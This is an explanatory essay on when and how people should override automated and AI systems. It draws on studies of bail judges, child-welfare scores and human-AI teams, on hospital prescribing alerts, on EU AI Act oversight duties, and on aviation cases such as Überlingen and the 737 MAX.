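The copilot took the controls almost immediately, a fast takeover by the measure used in most driving studies, but his first movements pushed the aircraft off a steady path. The left-hand airspeed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and by the time the captain returned, the danger came mainly from what the crew had done since the fault.

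All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the 2008–09 training season, but BEA found that the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. As the captain came into the cockpit, the recorded speeds became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to make things worse.

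An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and Bainbridge's advice for systems that can't be stopped immediately was to "buy time" with responses that operators have practised until they are automatic. Here, that would have meant keeping the aircraft steady while working out what had failed. This accident shows that a crew with several minutes to respond can waste them if its first actions make the situation worse, but a single accident can't show how often other crews coped with the same fault.

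### Designs that don't depend on a quick rescue

Designers can instead make the automation keep things safe until a person is ready to take over. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) takes this approach for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways. When the car approaches the limit of what it can handle, it issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. The driver has ten seconds to respond, according to the Department for Transport. If she doesn't, the car carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop.

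UNECE explains that the car's own screens must also suspend anything unrelated to driving as soon as the car issues the demand. This helps if the driver is watching a film on the dashboard, but it doesn't affect her phone.

Ten seconds is longer than the average of 8.65 seconds recommended in the experiments that Liang and colleagues compared. It is still too short for the slowest person in the British simulators, and the car can give that much notice only if it detects the problem early enough. The original regulation limited these cars to 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. The amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h, at which it covers 361 metres. A map may show roadworks that far ahead, but the car can't give ten seconds' notice of a load that falls off the lorry in front, so it has to brake for that by itself.

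Nuclear plants need a stricter approach because some failures develop faster than anyone could diagnose them. Bainbridge argued that a reactor that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost, and that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Nuclear designers in several countries use what they often call the 30-minute rule. Their safety analysis assumes that operators do nothing to help in the first half-hour of an accident, so automatic systems must keep the reactor safe for that long. Operators may still act sooner.

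Half an hour gives people time to work out what is happening in the plant, whereas ten seconds gives a driver time for little more than a look around. Both designs rely on automatic equipment that still works after the original failure, but an earthquake or a flood could damage the plant and its backup systems together. If an AI system needs help because conditions are unfamiliar, a fallback that uses the same model or sensors may fail for the same reason.

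### When stopping is dangerous

A machine in trouble cannot always safely stop and wait. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft or a complex plant may need someone or something to stabilise it instead. A car that stops can be hit from behind, which seems to be why the amended UN regulation permits 130 km/h only for cars that can change lane during a minimum-risk manoeuvre.

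Whether a car should stop by itself or first ask the driver to take over depends on how dangerous each option is. Suppose that 3% of drivers don't respond within ten seconds, and that they crash if the car has no fallback. Suppose also that 5% of those who do respond take over so badly that they crash.

| Plan | Crashes if stopping is fairly safe (1% of stops end in a crash) | Crashes if stopping is dangerous (10% of stops end in a crash) |
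|---|---|---|
| Call the driver, with no fallback | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Stop at once | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| Call the driver, and stop if she doesn't respond | 4.9% | 5.2% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a handover should come with a fallback. Adding a fallback reduces crashes in both cases, but calling the driver helps only when stopping is dangerous. When stopping is fairly safe, drivers who take over badly cause more crashes than the call prevents.

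A crisis can move a system from one column to the other. One car that stops in its lane may cause only a short delay, but the hundred or so robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan trapped passengers in fast traffic. A fleet operator therefore has to judge whether stopping is safe by what happens when many cars stop at once, possibly while their remote assistants are overloaded.

### Letting the time budget decide

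The right design depends on how the time available compares with the time slow responders need to take back control, understand the situation and act well.

| Time available | Suitable design | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too little even for an alert person | The system acts by itself and tells the person | A load falls onto the road just ahead |
| Enough for an alert supervisor, but not for a slow or distracted one | The system warns her and acts if she doesn't | The car in front moves aside to reveal a distant obstacle |
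| Enough for nearly everyone to understand and act | The system hands over, with a fallback if nobody responds | A map shows roadworks several kilometres ahead |

Designers should estimate these times for the conditions in which people will take over. Someone who is tired or already handling another problem will need longer, and a crisis may also leave less time. If no automatic action is safe and no person can respond in time, the remaining choice is to keep the system out of that situation, for instance by making the car drive more slowly or not using it in a storm.

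In the flood town, the software can work backwards from the water's arrival. The low streets take two hours to empty. If the water is three hours away, the forecaster has up to an hour to answer the page, check the gauges and order the evacuation. If it is two hours and five minutes away, a fixed ten-minute wait for her answer would leave some residents too little time to get out. The software should immediately send the evacuation text and page her, so that she can correct the text if it is wrong.

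This calculation needs an arrival time, but a model that keeps predicting 5.2 metres never predicts that the water will reach the low streets. The software should therefore start its countdown when the gauge passes the record, and assume that the river will keep rising at the fastest rate the town considers plausible.

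## Do people override the right decisions?

In the flood town, the forecaster distrusted a flat forecast and was right. Enough time and a working control let her act on that judgment, but they would also let her override a correct forecast on another night and send hundreds of people out of their homes for nothing.

Overriding a system reduces harm over many cases only if

errors corrected × harm each would have done > errors added × harm each does.

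Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer checks them all. She catches half the errors, which is 25, but also rejects 4% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 38 new errors. After her review, 63 outputs are wrong, 13 more than if nobody had checked. This happens even though she rejects wrong outputs at more than twelve times the rate of correct ones, because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. To break even, she could reject no more than 25 of the 950 correct outputs, or 2.6%.

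The same reviewer becomes useful if the system gets worse.

| Situation | Wrong before review | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 50 | 25 | 38 | 63 |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 200 | 100 | 32 | 132 |
| Unfamiliar conditions, and her judgement suffers too | 200 | 150 | 120 | 270 |

At her usual accuracy, her overrides reduce errors whenever the system is wrong more than about 7.4% of the time. That is a good argument for keeping overrides in a crisis, but it assumes she stays that accurate. In the last row, she catches only a quarter of the errors and rejects 15% of the correct outputs.

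The answer can also change when some errors do more harm than others. If each error she catches on the ordinary day would have left a street to flood, and each one she adds causes a needless evacuation that does a tenth as much harm, her 25 catches prevent far more harm than her 38 mistakes cause.

The example assumes that whenever she rejects a wrong output, she replaces it with a right one, but her own answer may be wrong too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions that a system had passed to people because the AI's confidence was low. Escalation rules are meant to send people this kind of case. The AI was wrong on 76 of the questions. People who saw its two likeliest answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the correct answer only 29%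 of the time, so most of them replaced one wrong answer with another.

### A person, an AI or both?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results largely reflect how well people judge when to accept the AI's advice.

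Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much performance typically varies. Combinations of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The outcome depended heavily on which of the two was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat them by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, produced both results:

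| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who spot fake reviews little better than chance have no sound basis for rejecting the AI's answer. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

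The better of the person or the AI system alone is a demanding standard for the two together, because an organisation has to choose between them before it knows which is better. It can use past results to choose in familiar conditions, but it has none for a record flood. A town might therefore reasonably keep both the model and the forecaster, even if the pair is slightly less accurate on ordinary days.

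Newer models have not removed the shortfall. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Only 54 of the experiments also measured the AI alone. In those, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outliers excluded. Peer review takes time, so many of these experiments probably used models well behind today's. If AI now outperforms people on more tasks, overrides may reduce accuracy more often.

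People and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. An escalation rule also divides work, but it usually gives the person whole cases, often the hardest ones.

People are also poor at detecting lies. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model that was 90% accurate were right only 76% of the time, even though the researchers had told them how accurate and how confident the model was.

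Human review can still help when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant fails to respond. The assistant was more accurate than unassisted people on every legal requirement, but people using it generally did better than either the assistant or people alone. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, probably because a reviewer can check a legal requirement against the documents. Someone judging whether a person is lying may have nothing to check.

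People may also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the data from the 2024 review and found tentative evidence of better results in experiments where people learned the outcomes of their decisions. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when people also received this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't. People who override AI systems in real settings often don't get this feedback. For example, a judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have turned up in court.

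### Ignoring good advice

People often reject good AI advice, as well as accepting bad advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 human judgements on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and news headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

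On average, the AI disagreed with the person in 34 of every 100 cases, and it was right in 21 of those and wrong in 13. People stuck to their own view in about 14 of the 21 cases where the AI was right, leaving errors it would have corrected, and in about 10 of the 13 where it was wrong, avoiding errors it would have caused.

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person decide when the two disagree. They calculated from existing data that this would have beaten ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. In disagreements where the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received its advice changed their minds.

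This method has two weaknesses in a crisis. It needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, when staff may already be overloaded. It also works badly when the AI is wrong, because people tend to make the same mistakes as the AI. The method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong, and about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time in these datasets. If the gains and losses stayed the same size, the method would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%.

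### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of overrides outside the laboratory. In August 2016, the county began using an algorithm to help call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20, and the software marked the highest-risk cases as mandatory investigations, which they could drop only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some inputs, often as zero, which made some of the scores wrong.

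*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but 57% of those the software had marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

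Later decisions suggest the workers were responding to real problems. When they investigated cases in that range whose scores were too low, more than half of families went on to receive child-welfare services, compared with 15% for the other cases in the range.

The workers could work around the fault without knowing about it because they could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records in the original data system, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before they had the algorithm. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who had only worked with the score would do as well. Showing workers the algorithm's inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

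The workers still investigated more than half of the wrongly marked cases, so their corrections were far from complete. Most of the errors in the scores were also small. The study shows how workers handled corrupted inputs, not how they would handle a crisis in which the records themselves no longer predict what will happen.

A later trial in another US county measured harm to children. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly varied whether teams of about five social workers could consult a similar score, which they were free to ignore. When teams had access to the score, 21% fewer children were later admitted to hospital with injuries, although they investigated no more cases overall. The teams' notes suggest that having the score freed them to discuss other information, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

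This is strong evidence for giving people an algorithm's advice, but the 21% doesn't measure the value of letting them override it. Measuring that would require a group in which the algorithm decided alone, which was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done alone and concluded that the workers using it probably did better. They also found that forcing teams to investigate every high-scoring case would probably not have helped.

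### What the successful judges knew

Bail judges did much worse in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023). In a large US city, an algorithm recommended whether to release defendants before trial, based on their risk of missing court or being arrested again. Judges often overrode it. Angelova and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge, so that lenient judges would not look worse just for releasing more people.

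Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Overall, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

These figures depend on estimates, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers therefore used the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate how those jailed by strict judges might have behaved. Several other estimation methods gave similar results.

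An audit of override rates would not have identified the good judges, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had about as many years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The good judges seem to differ from the others in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have.

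In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug or alcohol problems and financial resources. They were also more likely to release people on conditions such as treatment or counselling. The less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and relied more on cash bail. In their decisions, they also put too much weight on facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address.

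The less successful judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After a defendant in another case was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, these judges became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in their results. An emergency official might make a similar mistake by distrusting a model's forecasts after it missed a flood, even if nothing about the forecasts had changed.

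The successful judges and the child-welfare workers both had relevant facts about the person that the score left out or got wrong. An organisation can ask anyone who overrides a system to give such a fact. For example, "the gauge at the bridge is above the forecast" is a good reason to override a flood forecast, but "the system missed the last flood" may not be. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges what the best ones look for and, where that fails, limiting the discretion of the least skilled.

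### Following a broken robot

In an emergency, people may fail to override a machine even after seeing it fail. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each of 26 people to a meeting room, performing badly on the way for half of them. When the researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, all 26 people followed the robot.

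Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that people followed a robot that had just failed. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, and they ignored the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs. The researchers had expected people to abandon the robot. They suggest that it may have become an authority figure under time pressure.

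The experiment is weaker evidence of dangerous obedience than it may seem. The volunteers were mostly students, and some may have guessed that a university wouldn't lead them into a fire. The robot also sent them towards a real exit, so following it wasn't clearly a mistake. Htin writes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that every participant followed the robot towards a blocked exit, but by Georgia Tech's account, the robot directed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture only in a further test, and only some of them obeyed. Obvious errors during the emergency made people question the robot, although its earlier failures had not.

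### Forecasters against a better model

Human judgement is harder to defend in hurricane forecasting, where an AI model has a good record. According to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Google DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to 6 September 2026. Its average error was as much as 30% smaller for forecasts five days ahead. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength.

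The official hurricane forecast reflects human judgement about which models to trust. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* reports that forecasters compare and blend several models, which by 2026 included DeepMind's. If the average error in a storm's predicted path were the only measure, they would have done better to publish DeepMind's forecast unchanged.

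But forecasters also try to keep their forecasts steady. The centre's operations chief, Dan Brown, said individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Forecasters therefore adjust gradually until they are sure a change is real. They accept some loss of accuracy because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing.

Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in early September, shows the trade-off. DeepMind's forecasts of its path had the smallest errors overall, but the early ones kept changing. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre who compiled the season's figures, thought the official forecast settled on the right path sooner and more steadily.

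Steadier forecasts could be worth some loss of accuracy if they lead to better evacuations, but we can't tell whether they do from errors in storm tracks. Smoothing a forecast also doesn't necessarily require a person. In 2026, an automatic blend that corrects for each model's known biases gave the most accurate forecasts of storm strength. Forecasters have the strongest case for overriding the models when they know something the models don't, as the successful judges did.

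### The duty to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, resist automation bias, reject or reverse its outputs, and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, lending, sorting emergency calls and deciding which patients to treat first.

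Under the original Act, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't specify how often overseers must be right. The Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in an experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, but still reflected their own prejudices. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the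 AI.

The result is less surprising if each recommendation looks reasonable by itself. A recruiter may be unable to tell from one rejected candidate that an AI rejects too many women. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of oversight. One person checks individual outputs as they arrive, while others look for patterns across many decisions and can have the system retrained or redesigned. The second layer suits a hiring tool used for months, but the pattern may emerge too late in an emergency that lasts a day.

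In a broader criticism, Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in a 2022 article. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe enough to use. A government can answer any complaint about an algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. Green wants agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review.

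The bail study supports Green, since most of the judges' overrides made matters worse. The best counterexample is the Allegheny workers, who ignored faulty scores that the county would have acted on if the software had decided alone. Their case is a reason to keep people who can do this job, and Green's demand for evidence would help to identify them. But it doesn't justify assuming that any official with the power to override is a safeguard.

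Another objection concerns who takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447. Htin applies the idea to the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

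Fear of such blame can distort decisions about overrides before anything goes wrong. Htin notes that a social worker may be blamed for ignoring the data if she overrides a score and a child is hurt, and for enforcing bias if she follows a discriminatory score. But an algorithm can also protect its user from blame. Albright, an economist who studied bail decisions, found that a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. This is consistent with judges feeling safer taking a risk when they can point to a recommendation. In both cases, people may choose the option that is easiest to defend, even if another is more likely to be right.

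One possible objection to Elish is that the Uber driver had a duty to watch the road and neglected it. Htin accepts that people should remain responsible for reasonable care, but wants the law to require more of companies. Companies that use AI would have to train staff on its failures and design the work around human limits. If a system caused unexplained harm, courts would presume its developers negligent unless they could show that they had followed recognised safety standards. The EDPS likewise warns against using a human overseer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

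*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may override the system, see its confidence and limits when they decide, and face no career penalty if overriding slows their work. It also recommends that their training include cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

An organisation could use the same kind of exercise to measure whether its overseers help. An emergency call centre, for example, could give dispatchers past cases with known outcomes, some of them during a simulated surge, and count both the wrong recommendations they accept and the right ones they reject. The second count needs a large sample. In the opening example, a reviewer who rejects 2% of correct outputs reduces errors and one who rejects 4% adds to them, but telling the two apart reliably would take about 1,100 correct outputs per reviewer. Most organisations would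 have to pool results across their staff, which could hide the few people whose overrides help.

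## Should an override be easy or hard?

Since overrides can do more harm than good, an organisation may want to make them harder. Suppose the flood town's software has drafted an evacuation text and the forecaster wants to cancel it. The town could let her cancel it with one tap, make her type a reason, or require a second official to agree. Each extra step gives her a chance to notice her own mistake, but it also delays her when the software is wrong.

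| Design | Error it prevents | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Silent advice, such as a risk score in a corner of the screen | Needless interruption | Nobody reads it |
| A warning that one click dismisses (a soft stop) | An oversight by someone who would agree with the warning | Dismissal out of habit |
| A demand for a reason | Dismissal without any thought | A meaningless reason, typed to get past the box |
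| A colleague's consent | One person's lapse | Delay while the colleague is busy, or consent without checking |
| A hard stop, which blocks the action unless someone outside permits it | A dangerous action by someone set on taking it | A block on the rare case that needs the action |
| Automation that nobody can defeat | Human errors of the kind it covers | A fault that nobody can correct |

Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about whether pilots should be able to override the computer's limits. In normal operation, an Airbus's computers stop the pilot from exceeding certain limits however hard the pilot pulls, while Boeing has traditionally let pilots exceed such limits by using more force. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that neither approach is necessarily perfect. Both depend on the maker applying them consistently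 and explaining them clearly.

The right amount of friction depends on how often the person overriding the system is right. Suppose an extra step stops half of all mistaken overrides and a tenth of sound ones. On ordinary days, 40 of every 100 attempted overrides are mistaken, so the step prevents 20 errors and blocks six corrections. In a crisis, the model starts to fail and only 10 of every 100 attempted overrides are mistaken, so the same step prevents five errors and blocks nine corrections. A town that chose its level of friction based on ordinary days would have made overriding too hard on the night of the record flood.

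### A near hard stop in two hospitals

A trial at two Philadelphia hospitals shows how strongly friction can change what people do. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Between August 2006 and February 2007, Brian Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to one of two safeguards against prescribing the drugs together. The control group kept the existing safeguard, in which a pharmacist intervened. The other group had what Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, calls a "nearly hard stop". It blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

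The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave that response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the near hard stop and to 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

The hospitals' review board nevertheless stopped the trial early, because four patients in the near-hard-stop group needed a drug immediately and got it late. Two needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, none were harmed. The board had at first rejected the trial because its members thought the near hard stop was so obviously better that giving the control group anything less would be unethical.

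At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given the desired response to about 26 of the 194 alerts. The near hard stop therefore changed about 85 more orders, or 21 for each delayed treatment. It reduced harm overall if the average delay did less than 21 times as much harm as the average drug combination the alert prevented. The trial measured prescribing, not bleeding, so it can't show whether this was the case. Some of the prevented combinations may have been appropriate. Strom said that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs at these hospitals, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The ten-minute limit may also overstate the near hard stop's effect, because if a pharmacist persuaded a doctor to change the order an hour later, the change would not have counted.

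A surge would make the delays worse. Near hard stops usually let a clinician proceed after a call to the pharmacy, so when the pharmacists are overloaded, a near hard stop becomes a hard one. Many hospitals handle a similar problem with locked patient records by letting staff "break the glass", which opens the record at once and triggers a review afterwards. A prescribing system could do the same for drugs whose interaction takes days to cause harm, because a pharmacist would still have time to step in, but a review would come too late for an injection that can kill within minutes.

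A smaller obstacle may achieve nothing. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested an alert against prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians had to respond to the new alert before continuing, while the control group received a commercial alert that required no response. Clinicians gave the desired response to 25% of the new alerts and 28% of the commercial ones, so the extra step brought no detectable benefit. The two trials involved different drugs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the obstacle's size. Still, the comparison suggests that people quickly get past a step that takes only a click.

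Hospitals can also reserve hard stops, which clinicians cannot dismiss, for the most dangerous drug interactions. In 2009, Paterno and colleagues compared two teaching hospitals that used the same database of drug interactions. One ranked its alerts by severity and the other displayed them all alike. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 34% at the second. Those alerts were hard stops at the first hospital, so the moderately severe alerts, which clinicians could dismiss, are better evidence. Clinicians accepted 29% of these at the hospital that ranked its alerts and 10% at the other. Other differences between the hospitals could explain some of that gap, and the study did not measure whether patients fared better. But clinicians at the second hospital dismissed two-thirds of the most severe alerts, which is a strong argument against making every alert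 look the same.

### Überlingen: two instructions at once

A doctor who dismisses an alert usually has time to reconsider, but the crews of two airliners on a collision course may have half a minute, and each crew's choice depends on the other's.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate instructions so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". At high altitude, the pilots hear this instruction about 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and they must carry it out themselves.

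According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the air traffic controller in Zurich ordered the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a climb instruction to the Tupolev and a descent instruction to the Boeing. One of the Tupolev's pilots objected that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too.

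The controller had less information about the two aircraft than TCAS did. He was alone, moving between two screens ten feet apart to deal with a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and his telephones, so a controller in Germany who could see the danger called three times but could not get through. The lone controller told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was coming from their left. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, while he was busy at the other screen.

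Yet a person overruling a better-informed machine only partly explains the collision. The aircraft collided because one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS. Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet, and they collided at 34,890. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed more than 1,000 feet below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, they would also have missed each other.

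Both crews were following their manuals. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing's operator taught its crews to follow TCAS even when the controller said otherwise. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, lists these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the systemic causes, along with the air navigation company's practice of leaving one controller on duty at night.

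A near-collision in Japan 17 months earlier had exposed the same conflict. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed him even though TCAS then instructed them to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The 747 dived at the last moment to pass underneath, seriously injuring nine people on board.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, then strengthened its procedures, effective 27 November 2003, to stress that pilots should follow a TCAS instruction and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The only exception is an instruction that would itself endanger the aircraft. A pilot who disagrees for any other reason should comply anyway, because the other crew's safety depends on it. Engineers still didn't assume that every pilot would obey, so a 2008 version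 of TCAS can reverse its instructions in more of the cases where both aircraft are climbing or descending together.

### The 737 MAX: an override that kept expiring

It made sense to give TCAS priority because it had good information about the other aircraft. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the automation had bad information and was hard to override. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

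*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes two crashes that followed false sensor readings. On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS automatically pushed the nose down, and the pilots brought it back up with switches on their control wheels. The switches stopped MCAS, but it could activate again after five seconds if the reading stayed high. In the last six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots fully countered all but the last few of these commands before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

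The pilots needed to flip two other switches, which cut the electric power to the part of the tail that MCAS moved. A different crew had found these switches on the same aircraft's previous flight, with help from a third person in the cockpit, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design, certification* (2019). After landing, the captain reported the speed and altitude warnings but not the nose-down movements or the switches that had stopped them, so the next crew had no chance to learn from the override.

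The following March, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 appear to have used the right switches, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The flight data suggest that the electric power was back on about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and act immediately. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but left out the other effects of a false sensor reading. In the real flights, the control column shook and the speed and altitude displays disagreed, so the pilots had to sort out several apparent emergencies at once. Indonesian investigators found that the flight manual and training didn't mention MCAS, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in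 Indonesia, report finds*.

The most natural response, pulling the control column against the tail movement, had also stopped working. On Boeing airliners going back to the 707, this halted a runaway tail movement, so pilots had good reason to expect it to work. Satcom Guru's *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), an engineer's analysis that quotes an international review of the aircraft, points out that MCAS disabled this feature on the MAX. CSET advises makers who depart from an established design philosophy to justify the change and make it clear to existing users.

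FAA (2022) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its degree of control over the tail as separate safety issues. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, according to an FAA passage quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee. GlobalSpec's *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash* reports that MCAS now activates only once in response to a false reading, and that pilots can always overpower it with the control column. An override should therefore last until the person cancels it, and the person's instinctive movement should trigger it.

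### Automation that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in fighter jets takes control from pilots far more abruptly than MCAS did, yet pilots seem to like it. It compares the jet's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the jet is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control. The pilot doesn't have to do anything but, according to Defence Blog, can override the system.

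The system is meant to keep fighter jets from flying into the ground, a common cause of pilot deaths. DefenceTalk cites 34 such crashes by US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to these crashes and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them.

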